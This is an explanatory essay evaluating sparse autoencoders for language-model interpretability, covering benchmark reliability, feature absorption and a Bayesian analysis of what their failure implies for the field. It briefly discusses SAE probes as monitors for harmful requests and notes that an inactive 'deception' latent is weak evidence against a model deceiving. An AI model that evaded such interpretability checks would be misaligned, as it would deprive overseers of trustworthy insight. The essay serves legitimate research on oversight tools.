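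By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent matched to it pointed in a nearly unrelated direction.

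Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAE dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones. This counts against the idea that the model has a very long, fixed list of features and each SAE finds a different sample of them, since larger samples from the same list should overlap more. If that idea were right, the latents would be real, though any one dictionary would be incomplete. Paulo and Belrose prefer to think of an SAE as one of several useful ways to divide up the space of activations.

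The extent of the problem depends on the SAE's design and the amount of training data. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent than top-k SAEs, and earlier researchers had found more than 90% overlap between small SAEs of that kind on GPT-2. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the latents closely matched the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already fairly close to that of the larger run at 5 million tokens, so it was a poor guide to whether the latents had settled. More data probably doesn't solve the problem completely, since Paulo and Belrose had used 8 billion tokens for Pythia.

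Ghosh and colleagues describe a finding that the latents which change from run to run carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction. These latents also fall within small groups of dimensions that do recur, so the runs seem to recover the same region of the space but with different axes. This makes the inconsistency less serious for anyone who treats a group of latents as a unit. It remains more of a problem for labels and interventions, which usually apply to one latent at a time. The finding also leaves open whether the model has one correct set of axes.

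### A test with known features

Even if two runs found the same features, both could be wrong. A direct test needs features that are known in advance. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct settings, 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They used 32 features per dimension, in line with the size of the dictionaries that researchers train on real models, whereas Conjecture's encouraging 2022 experiment had used only two.

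They tested four designs: top-k, JumpReLU, Matryoshka (a nested design described below) and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token. When all the features were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200), yet their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations, which would normally look respectable.

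In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real text. Top-k recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs between 7% and 9%, though all four accounted for about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

Top-k's near-perfect score in the first version shows that the features were recoverable there, so an impossible task does not explain the other designs' poor results. These results are strong evidence that a good reconstruction can come from the wrong features, but weaker evidence about real models. Nobody knows how many features per dimension a language model has, and the artificial features occurred independently of each other, which real ones do not.

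Top-k's success also depends on how many active latents researchers choose, and they can't look up the right number for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss another artificial test, with 128 known features, in which top-k's recovery rate fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when researchers raised the number of active latents from 20 to 50.

### Partly random baselines

Researchers cannot count recovered features in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore asked how well an SAE would score if it had little chance to learn the features. They built three handicapped versions:

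- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's matrix stays random, so the pattern of text that activates each latent is largely random too. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

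They compared these with fully trained SAEs on the standard measures. The interpretability score comes from the usual automated check of latents' descriptions, here with 100 passages for each latent. Half of the passages activate the latent, so guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing here classifies texts using the single most suitable latent, and guessing again scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether replacing some latent values can change one fact without disturbing others. A successful edit might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer about which language Parisians speak remains French.

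The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 in sparse probing, against 0.72 for the SAEs, and 0.73 in causal editing, against 0.72. These figures use the best baseline for each measure, which makes the match look closer than it was for any one baseline. The table gives fuller results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 160 latents active per token.

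| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Training an SAE helps, but often by surprisingly little. The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE at probing but is much worse at editing, while the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 statistical comparisons for each measure, across two models and two SAE designs. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

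The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that turns by 37 degrees keeps a component of 0.8 along its original direction and gains a component of 0.6 in whatever new direction training moves it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so an alignment of 0.6 with a real feature would be substantial. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these latents have practically no chance of coming within 37 degrees of a given feature, but this does not rule out partial alignment.

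A tighter limit of 0.95 reduces the possible new component to about 0.31. With that limit, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the scores evidently do not depend much on how far the latents can move.

The frozen encoder is the closest to pure chance, and it still scored 0.64 in probing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the dictionary is so large. With more than 70,000 latents, almost any concept will match a few of them by chance, and the test uses the best match.

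A good score on these measures is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. This doesn't show that a trained SAE's latents are arbitrary, since it might have found many real features that barely raised its score because the measures are too blunt. Korznikov and colleagues say the same, calling their results "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

A tenth of the way through training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its latents were still close to their random starting directions. Much of its accuracy apparently came from combining nearly arbitrary directions well. The researchers present this as an unconfirmed hypothesis about how SAEs work.

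### How reliable the benchmarks are

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs. He repeated each test on the same SAE with different random choices, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and checked some of the measures on artificial activations with 16,384 known features.

Two measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents linked to one concept and checks whether this degrades a classifier for that concept more than classifiers for related ones. Spurious correlation removal switches off latents to break an unwanted association, such as one between profession and gender. At some settings, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin also built a perfect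 SAE from the true features of the artificial data, and spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Sparse probing did better, especially in a version based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, but SAEs of quite different quality could get nearly the same score. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features of the artificial data, although the average similarity between an SAE's latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

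The older version of the test, with one latent and five datasets, is also noisy. Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in the experiments with random baselines is smaller than that, although those figures are averages over three runs, which makes them somewhat steadier. This supports the more cautious reading of the baselines, that the measures don't reliably distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. It also casts doubt on many of the improvements reported for new SAE designs, which are no larger than the noise.

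### The most active latents

Most interpretability scores also count all latents equally, although some contribute far more to the activations than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) sorted the latents of more than 600 SAEs by their average share of the total activity. They then gave a language model three passages and a description of a latent, and asked it to rank the passages by how strongly each activated the latent.

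The model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most active quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would give about 17%. The difference between the two groups is small, and two of the seven designs did not show it clearly, but the model did worse on the most active latents, where errors do the most damage to an explanation. A separate experiment on artificial data, with no language model as judge, gave a similar result.

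The most active quarter of latents also had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent, where near-duplicates are latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Zhang and Wang call one form of this redundancy "feature sharding", in which several latents write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts.

In an SAE for Pythia 160M, for example, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, but only 7 times together. Adding either latent's direction to the model's activations raised the probability of the same chosen word by a similar amount. Someone using this SAE to trace the model's reasoning could report different causes for its outputs on two sentences when the model was doing much the same thing in both. Ordinary checks would not catch this, because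 sharding a feature across latents leaves the reconstruction accurate and the latents sparse.

### What newer designs can fix

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these are faults of particular designs. Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are the best example. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents inside one another. Each had to rebuild the activation without help from the latents outside it. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss is

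loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the five sizes. Sparsity comes from the BatchTopK rule.

The nesting removes much of the incentive for absorption. If the word "short" has its own latent only in one of the larger dictionaries, the smallest dictionary must represent the word with general latents. The "starts with S" latent then has to be active on "short", as it is on other words that start with S.

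With about 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. Splitting also declined, from an average of three latents per first letter to one. The reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that a short-sighted training objective caused these faults, and that they are not fundamental to SAEs. They hope that other problems will have similarly simple solutions.

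The argument is persuasive for absorption. Researchers had found absorption in every SAE they examined, and a modest change to the training removed most of it. Evidently, a fault can occur in all existing SAEs without being inherent to the method.

The other faults have been harder to fix. Matryoshka was among the three designs that recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features in the second artificial test. Those features were independent, whereas Matryoshka is meant for hierarchies. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on the artificial benchmark that Chanin used, which does contain hierarchies, and Matryoshka still came last. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka, against 0.64 for top-k.

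Zhang and Wang found that the most active latents of Matryoshka SAEs were still harder to describe than the rest, by 4 percentage points. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee that different training runs produce the same latents. Some of the original evidence for the design is also weaker now, because two of the measures on which it did best were the two that failed Chanin's checks. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, so his results do not affect those figures.

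### Real features and useful latents

An SAE could find the model's real features and still perform worse than a linear probe, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged. Switching off a real feature may also have no visible effect because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a model with two routes to the same answer can use one when the other is blocked.

A latent can also be useful without being one of the model's features. The researcher who used an SAE to spot that harmful requests lacked question marks needed only a latent that happened to track question marks. Similarly, an intervention can change a model's answer without showing how the model normally reaches it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where researchers edited along a direction with two parts, one that varied with the concept but had no influence on the output, and another that could influence the output but was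 normally inactive. The edit carried a signal from the first part to the second. This changed the answer by a route the model did not otherwise use, so the successful edit gave a wrong account of how the model normally reached its answer.

How much it matters whether latents match the features a model uses depends on the aim. Inaccurate latents can still be useful for discovery, because researchers can check what they suggest. A complete explanation needs accurate latents, because its parts are supposed to be the model's own. Verification demands even more accuracy. An inactive "deception" latent is weak evidence that a model isn't deceiving anyone if a narrower latent may have absorbed the case at hand and activated instead. This would be true even if sparse autoencoders outperformed linear probes in every comparison.

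## From the failure of one method to the failure of a program

A sceptic can draw a much broader conclusion from these results than that SAEs are a poor tool. The conclusion concerns the interpretability program, the claim that people can understand a model's internals well enough for some stated aim, by whatever method. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. SAEs were the program's best method.
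2. SAEs failed.
3. If the program's best method fails, its other methods will fail too.
4. Therefore the program will fail.

The argument is valid, because a program without a working method cannot reach its aim. Whether its three premises are true depends a good deal on which aim the sceptic has in mind.

### The three premises

SAEs were probably the best method for explaining a network completely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review written while enthusiasm for SAEs was growing, describes a field that aims to specify everything a network computes, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program). That requires a list of the network's parts, and SAEs were the leading candidate to supply one. agarriga, who thinks researchers have been too quick to give up on SAEs, calls them "humanity's best attempt to date" at separating out the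 concepts a language model uses. But SAEs were never the best method for detecting a known property, because linear probes already existed and worked better.

SAEs also became the leading method partly because they were convenient. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms for sparse dictionary learning before settling on the SAE, which they called weak but which could handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the model cannot access, because recovering sparse features exactly is a hard computational problem that a language model does not solve at every layer. An SAE is built much like one of the model's own layers, so it should have about the same power. These were sensible reasons to choose a weak algorithm, but its failure is weak evidence about what a stronger one would find.

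SAEs have also failed more clearly at some aims than at others. Current SAEs have done badly at explaining models completely. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were clearly far from capturing a standard set of the model's true concepts, and that such a set might not exist. It is much less clear that SAEs have failed as a tool for discovery, and the same team expected them to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. The overall pattern of results troubled the team. If SAEs had been a big step forward, researchers should have easily found tasks where SAEs beat the baselines, but they had found few. The team did not regard any one negative result as strong evidence, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs.

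The sceptic's argument depends most on the premise that if the best method fails, the others will too. This is false as a general rule. In the harmful-requests experiment, the SAE probes fell short, but a linear probe on the same activations was almost perfect.

The sceptic can fall back on a narrower rule, that if SAEs cannot explain a model completely, no other method will. Linear probes are not a counterexample, since nobody expects a probe to explain a whole model. The narrower rule also has some support, because researchers turned to SAEs after rejecting other routes. One was to train models without superposition, which Bricken and colleagues eventually judged "fundamentally non-viable". They used a small example to show why neurons in such models stayed polysemantic.

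Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its training text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one occurs at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict the next token perfectly after A, but otherwise it can do no better than split its prediction evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so the neuron ends up responding to two features even though there is no superposition. If SAEs were the most promising approach left after arguments like this ruled out others, the remaining approaches had looked less promising.

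That ranking was a guess, and it covered only the methods people had thought of by 2023. More importantly, we should expect two methods to fail together only if they would fail for the same reason. If a bridge collapses because the riverbed is soft, any other bridge at that spot is in danger, but if it collapses because a weld broke, another bridge there may be fine. Even to defend the narrower rule, the sceptic needs to know why SAEs failed, and a low score could have many causes.

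### What a failed prediction refutes

Philosophers of science call this difficulty Duhem's problem, after the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that scientists can't derive predictions from a hypothesis alone. They also need many other assumptions, about their instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. If a prediction fails, scientists can infer that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't tell them which.

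Duhem's example was an experiment by the physicist Léon Foucault. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault's experiment indicated the opposite. Duhem argued that this refuted only the whole system from which physicists had derived the prediction, and not, as many people thought, the particle theory by itself. The mistake might lie in an assumption about how water acts on the particles, and with enough effort physicists could have built a system that kept the particles and agreed with Foucault's result.

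The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief if they change enough others, even if they have to dismiss their own observations as hallucinations. He did not think this would usually be reasonable. Gillies, in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, objects to the common habit of treating the two claims as one. Duhem's more modest claim is enough for the case of SAEs.

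Two episodes from astronomy show why no fixed policy for assigning blame will work. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory. A defender of interpretability who blames the SAE may be right, as astronomers were about Neptune, or wrong, as they were about Vulcan.

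The prediction that SAEs would do well in practical tests also rested on a group of assumptions. From the narrowest to the broadest, they were roughly these:

- The particular SAE was good of its kind, with a large enough dictionary and enough suitable training data.
- The test was fair. Its labels and scores were reliable, and the task was one on which a good SAE would do well.
- The SAE's design was sound, including the way it enforced sparsity.
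- Sparse dictionary learning can recover a model's features. This covers SAEs and their relatives, such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers or models.
- The shared assumptions hold, for example that features are directions and that few are active at once.
- The program can reach its aim, whether that is discovery, complete explanation or verification.

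Several disputes in the earlier comparisons are about which item in this list contains the error. Chanin found two standard measures so unreliable that a bad score on them might be caused by the test itself. Peng and colleagues also blame the test, but their objection is that it starts from known concepts.

The failure of SAEs does not count equally against the aims at the end of the list. The prediction that an SAE would help detect harmful requests did not assume that verification is possible, so a failure on that task cannot directly show that verification is impossible. It can still make verification less likely by removing a tool that researchers had hoped to use for it.

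Duhem's problem has no solution in logic alone, but scientists routinely solve particular cases of it. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) explains this by separating a logical version of the problem from an epistemic one, in which scientists can use further information about the system they are testing. For SAEs, the DeepMind team provided some of that information when it tried to work out what had gone wrong in its own experiment.

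### Four explanations of one result

Smith and colleagues had expected sparse SAE probes to cope better than linear probes with unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, but the SAE probes did worse. To explain this, they distinguish three things a probe can learn from its training examples: noise, which is peculiar to those examples; spurious correlations, which hold for all text of the same kind but not for other kinds; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. Both sorts of probe were nearly perfect on new examples of the familiar kind, so noise was not the problem. The SAE probes must have been worse at separating the true signal from the spurious correlations. The team offers four possible reasons.

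Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts. If so, even a perfect SAE, with one latent for each concept the model uses, would need a great many latents to detect it. The team considers this the most serious possibility for SAEs as a method, since harmful intent is the sort of thing people want to detect. Harmful intent might instead be a vague concept that depends on the views of whoever labelled the data, but then it is odd that the linear probe did so well on requests from other sources.

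If this explanation is right, the failure comes from either the choice of task or the shared assumption that the concepts people care about match a small number of features in the model. A mistake in that assumption would also be a problem for complete explanation, because an accurate account of why a model judged a request harmful might be too long for anyone to follow.

Researchers could test without an SAE whether harmful intent is a simple function of a few ingredients. They could train separate linear probes for violence, danger, profanity and other likely ingredients, then train a classifier that sees only the scores of a few of these probes. If the classifier did as well as the original linear probe on unfamiliar requests, harmful intent would be a simple function of those ingredients, and the SAE would become the more likely source of the failure. If it did badly, the result would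 be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have picked the wrong ingredients.

**The SAE may have learned the basic concepts badly.** Feature absorption could cause this, since it leaves gaps in a latent that otherwise looks right. The fault would then lie with the particular SAE or its design, or with sparse dictionary learning if no design avoided the problem. The separate probes for violence and the rest could help test this too. Researchers could take the requests that the SAE probe got wrong and check whether the "violence" latent was inactive when the violence probe gave a high score. If absorption is the cause, an SAE design with less of it should make fewer of these mistakes.

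**The dictionary may be missing some of the necessary directions.** The SAE probe would then have to approximate them with the latents it had. The problem would most naturally lie in the particular SAE, because its dictionary was too small or its training data unsuitable. The lower scores of the probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions are some evidence that directions are missing.

A more direct test would be to train a probe on the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, x − x̂. If that remainder predicted harmful intent in unfamiliar requests, the SAE would be leaving out useful information. A larger dictionary ought to help if the SAE is missing directions, but it could make things worse if the problem is feature absorption.

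Besides training the SAE on real conversations, the team had tried two other remedies. They reset some of the latents, in case all of them were already in use and could not adapt to new concepts, and they added the probes' training prompts to the SAE's training data. Neither change made a clear difference. This is mild evidence that the SAE did not lack spare latents or relevant examples, although the researchers suspect that their setup was too noisy to reveal small improvements.

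**The dictionary may represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones.** A good SAE should have a latent for question marks as well as one for violence. If question marks happen to separate the training examples, sparsity won't make a probe favor the violence latent. The SAE could then be working as intended, and the team would have been wrong to argue that sparsity would help a probe generalize. Researchers could check this by planting a spurious pattern. They could, for instance, end every harmful training request with an exclamation mark, reverse the pattern in the test set, and compare how much the performance of the two kinds of probe dropped. The team points out that one could also remove suspicious latents from the SAE probe, though its cleaning of the data had already had much the same effect.

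Smith and colleagues guess that several of these explanations are partly true. In hindsight, they are much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar doubt about their own 113 tasks. The less sure we are that a perfect SAE would have passed, the less the failure counts against SAEs or anything further down the list.

None of the four explanations is that the program as a whole is at fault. The result itself rules out the simplest version of that explanation, that the activations don't contain the information in a readable form, because the linear probe, a very simple tool, could read it. So leaving that version out doesn't have to reflect bias among interpretability researchers.

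The team doubted that SAEs or related methods such as transcoders and crosscoders would transform interpretability any time soon, and thought they might never do so. But it said that interpreting the concepts in a model's activations was still a crucial problem. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes the team's move to what Nanda calls a more pragmatic vision, in which it chooses tasks that matter for the safety of current models and where progress is measurable. The team continued to work on interpretability, but with a more modest aim than complete explanation.

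### How far confidence should fall

Even without a full diagnosis, we can calculate how far a failure should lower someone's confidence, given their prior beliefs. The philosopher Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, does this for a puzzle about the moon. In the nineteenth century, the moon seemed to be gradually speeding up. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had apparently derived the effect from Newton's theory, but then John Couch Adams found a mistake in the derivation, and the theory no longer agreed with the observations. Astronomers hardly doubted Newton's theory, and instead gave up an assumption few had thought about, that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

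Dorling argues that this was rational. Suppose an astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about friction 0.6, and treated the two as independent. Suppose also that rival theories able to explain the moon's motion without friction made up only 2% of the probability the astronomer gave to all of Newton's rivals. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, the probability of the theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

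The theory survives because its rivals accounted for the moon's motion no better, and not just because it started out more probable. Even if the astronomer starts with a probability of 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the assumption, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.067. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Most rival theories were consistent with rising living standards, so the failed prediction counted heavily against Marx's theory.

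Interpretability is closer to Marx's position than to Newton's. Its main rival is the view that nobody will understand these networks well enough, and on that view the failure of SAEs is just what one would expect. The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(SAEs fail | program sound) / P(SAEs fail | program unsound)

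The program is "sound" here if some method can achieve its aim. Suppose someone gives this a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5, and thinks SAEs would fail with probability 0.95 if the program were unsound. If they also see SAEs as only one attempt among several, and think SAEs would fail with probability 0.6 even if the program were sound, then after SAEs fail, their odds that the program is sound are 1.5 × 0.6 / 0.95, or about 0.95, which is a probability of 0.49. If they had instead been confident that a sound program would succeed through SAEs, and had given SAEs only a 0.1 probability of failing in that case, their odds would fall to about 0.16, which is a probability of 0.14.

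The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, always with a 0.95 chance of failure if the program is unsound.

| Chance of SAE failure if the program is sound | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.6 | Starting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A failure therefore counts against the program in proportion to how much people had staked on the method beforehand. Two people who started with very different confidence in the program can also end up with the same confidence. An enthusiast who started at 0.9 and staked nearly everything on SAEs ends at 0.49, and so does a more cautious person who started at 0.6 and staked much less.

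The bottom row describes a defender who thinks the failure of SAEs is no evidence about the program. That position is consistent, but it implies that success would have been no evidence either, because if SAEs were just as likely to fail whether or not the program was sound, they were also just as likely to succeed. By contrast, the person who started at 0.6 and gave failure a 0.6 chance would have risen to 0.92 if SAEs had succeeded. Anyone who took the early results of 2023 and 2024 as evidence for interpretability should accept that the failure is some evidence against it.

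The philosopher Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that calculations like Dorling's only describe how people assign blame and cannot show who is right. If the astronomer's numbers for the theory and the assumption are swapped, the same calculation leads to blaming Newton's theory instead of the assumption about friction. Mayo thinks scientists should instead test the theory and each assumption separately. If an assumption has never passed a test that would probably have exposed an error in it, a failed prediction gives no good reason to blame the main theory. The failed prediction doesn't prove the assumption false either, because that would take separate positive evidence.

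For SAEs, researchers have some of that positive evidence. In the experiments on artificial data, several designs missed nearly all the known features, and one team found absorption in every language-model SAE it examined. Neither finding depends on how well SAEs detect harmful requests. Both also weaken the sceptic's case. Once we know that an SAE has missed many of the features, we should expect it to do poorly on a practical task whether or not the program is sound, so we learn little more about the program when it does.

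This does not entirely excuse the program, because the faults in SAEs are themselves evidence about whether it is sound. The calculation needed the probability that a sound program's leading method would turn out to have such faults after several years of work. Mayo is right that the arithmetic cannot supply that probability, but people wrote down what they expected of SAEs before most of the bad results came in, and those expectations can help us estimate it.

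### How much researchers had staked on SAEs

Statements from before 2025 are the best evidence of what people expected from SAEs, because sceptics and defenders of interpretability now both have a reason to misremember. Sceptics may exaggerate what researchers promised, and defenders may recall thinking that SAEs were unlikely to work.

Anthropic made the boldest statement in October 2023, when it said that the next main obstacle was engineering. The same announcement called interpretability one of the company's longest-term bets on AI safety. Taken literally, the remark about engineering implies that SAEs are unlikely to fail if the program is sound, with a probability of perhaps 0.2 or less. But it was a short summary for the public, based on a result from a single-layer model.

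The accompanying paper by Bricken and colleagues was more guarded. They looked for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. They also took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. They were strongly committed to the need to split activations into independent parts, but much less committed to the SAE as the way to do it.

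Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability research, wrote about verification five months earlier in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), before the company had published its SAE results. He wanted eventually to support claims such as that a model will never lie to its users, and thought this might be possible if researchers could both solve superposition and scale their methods to large models. He called the idea highly speculative and gave it "a significant chance of not working". He also considered having AI systems do the interpreting, which might solve the problem of scale, but noted that the known methods of this kind would still require a solution to superposition.

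Olah did not consider linear probes an adequate substitute. In an image model, a probe may appear to find a detector for dogs' heads in a layer that has only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because those together predict a dog's head very well. If he is right, the success of probes in the later tests does little to make up for the failure of SAEs when the aim is a complete explanation.

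The effort that went into SAEs also suggests that researchers had high hopes for them. In 2025, Smith and colleagues said that the field's large investment had made most sense if SAEs might transform everything else in interpretability. But effort is an imperfect guide to confidence, because a method with a modest chance of success can deserve a lot of work if success would be valuable enough.

For the goal of complete explanation, these statements seem to justify a probability of 0.3 to 0.6 that SAEs would fail even if the program were sound. Someone who began with 0.6 confidence in the program should then have fallen to between 0.32 and 0.49, which is a substantial loss of confidence but well short of a refutation.

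Verification depended on the same hoped-for list of features, so a similar range seems reasonable. Its starting point should be much lower, given how speculative Olah considered it, and belief in it would fall from 0.2 to between 0.07 and 0.14. Belief in discovery falls the least, because most of the tests concerned concepts researchers already knew, and SAEs could easily do badly on those even if models contain plenty worth discovering. If such results have a 0.8 chance of occurring when the program is sound, belief falls only from 0.6 to 0.56.

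These estimates treat the failure as specific to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues relied far more on the idea that activations can be split into independent parts. Evidence against that idea would weaken the case for complete explanation much more, whichever method researchers used.

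## Assumptions that several methods share

Some other methods make some of the same assumptions about networks as SAEs, so they could fail for the same reasons. The table shows how much some common methods depend on three of these shared assumptions.

| Method | Features in superposition | Features are directions | One correct decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders | Yes, as the reason for a large dictionary | Yes | Only if latents are meant to be the model's own parts |
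| Linear probes | No | Yes, for the chosen property | No |
| Steering | No | Yes, roughly | No |
| Reading neurons | No, and it works best if neurons are free of it | No | Only for claims to have found "the" mechanism |
| Matching a network to an algorithm | No | Usually | Only for claims to have found "the" algorithm |

### Superposition and the case for reading neurons

Researchers give an SAE far more latents than a layer has neurons because of superposition. If each neuron had its own intelligible function, they could study neurons directly, without a second network. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that each neuron does have one. Cammarata works at the AI startup Goodfire and earlier helped produce some of the evidence for superposition that he now rejects.

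That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to two seemingly unrelated things, cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The other classic example was a circuit (a group of connected neurons) that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector fed into neurons for dogs. They assumed that the network was storing information about the car in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

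At first, people could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture and the weak tools of the time. With later architectural improvements, and no change to the model's size or training data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. His most telling result comes from training versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, because his view and superposition predict different outcomes. If superposition were at work, the small networks should have represented unrelated things with the same neurons for lack of room. Instead, a small network had one neuron for cars in general, and larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

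For language models he relies on what he calls preliminary audits. Neurons in these models can take positive or negative values, so he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. He thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise as neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters, so someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its jobs unrelated.

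If he is right, SAEs failed because they were trying to separate features that did not overlap. They would then have been almost certain to fail whether or not the program was sound, so their failure would be no reason to doubt it. Confidence in the program might even rise, since the parts that researchers wanted would already have been visible. But the failure of SAEs is not evidence for his view. On artificial data whose features did overlap, most SAE designs still missed nearly all of them, so SAEs would probably have done badly whether or not he is right.

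### How well the neuron results hold up

Some of the support comes from outside Goodfire. Before the essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research lab Transluce had tested how many neurons account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). They ranked neurons by estimated influence, kept the top ones, set the rest to their average values and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, and SAE latents did no better.

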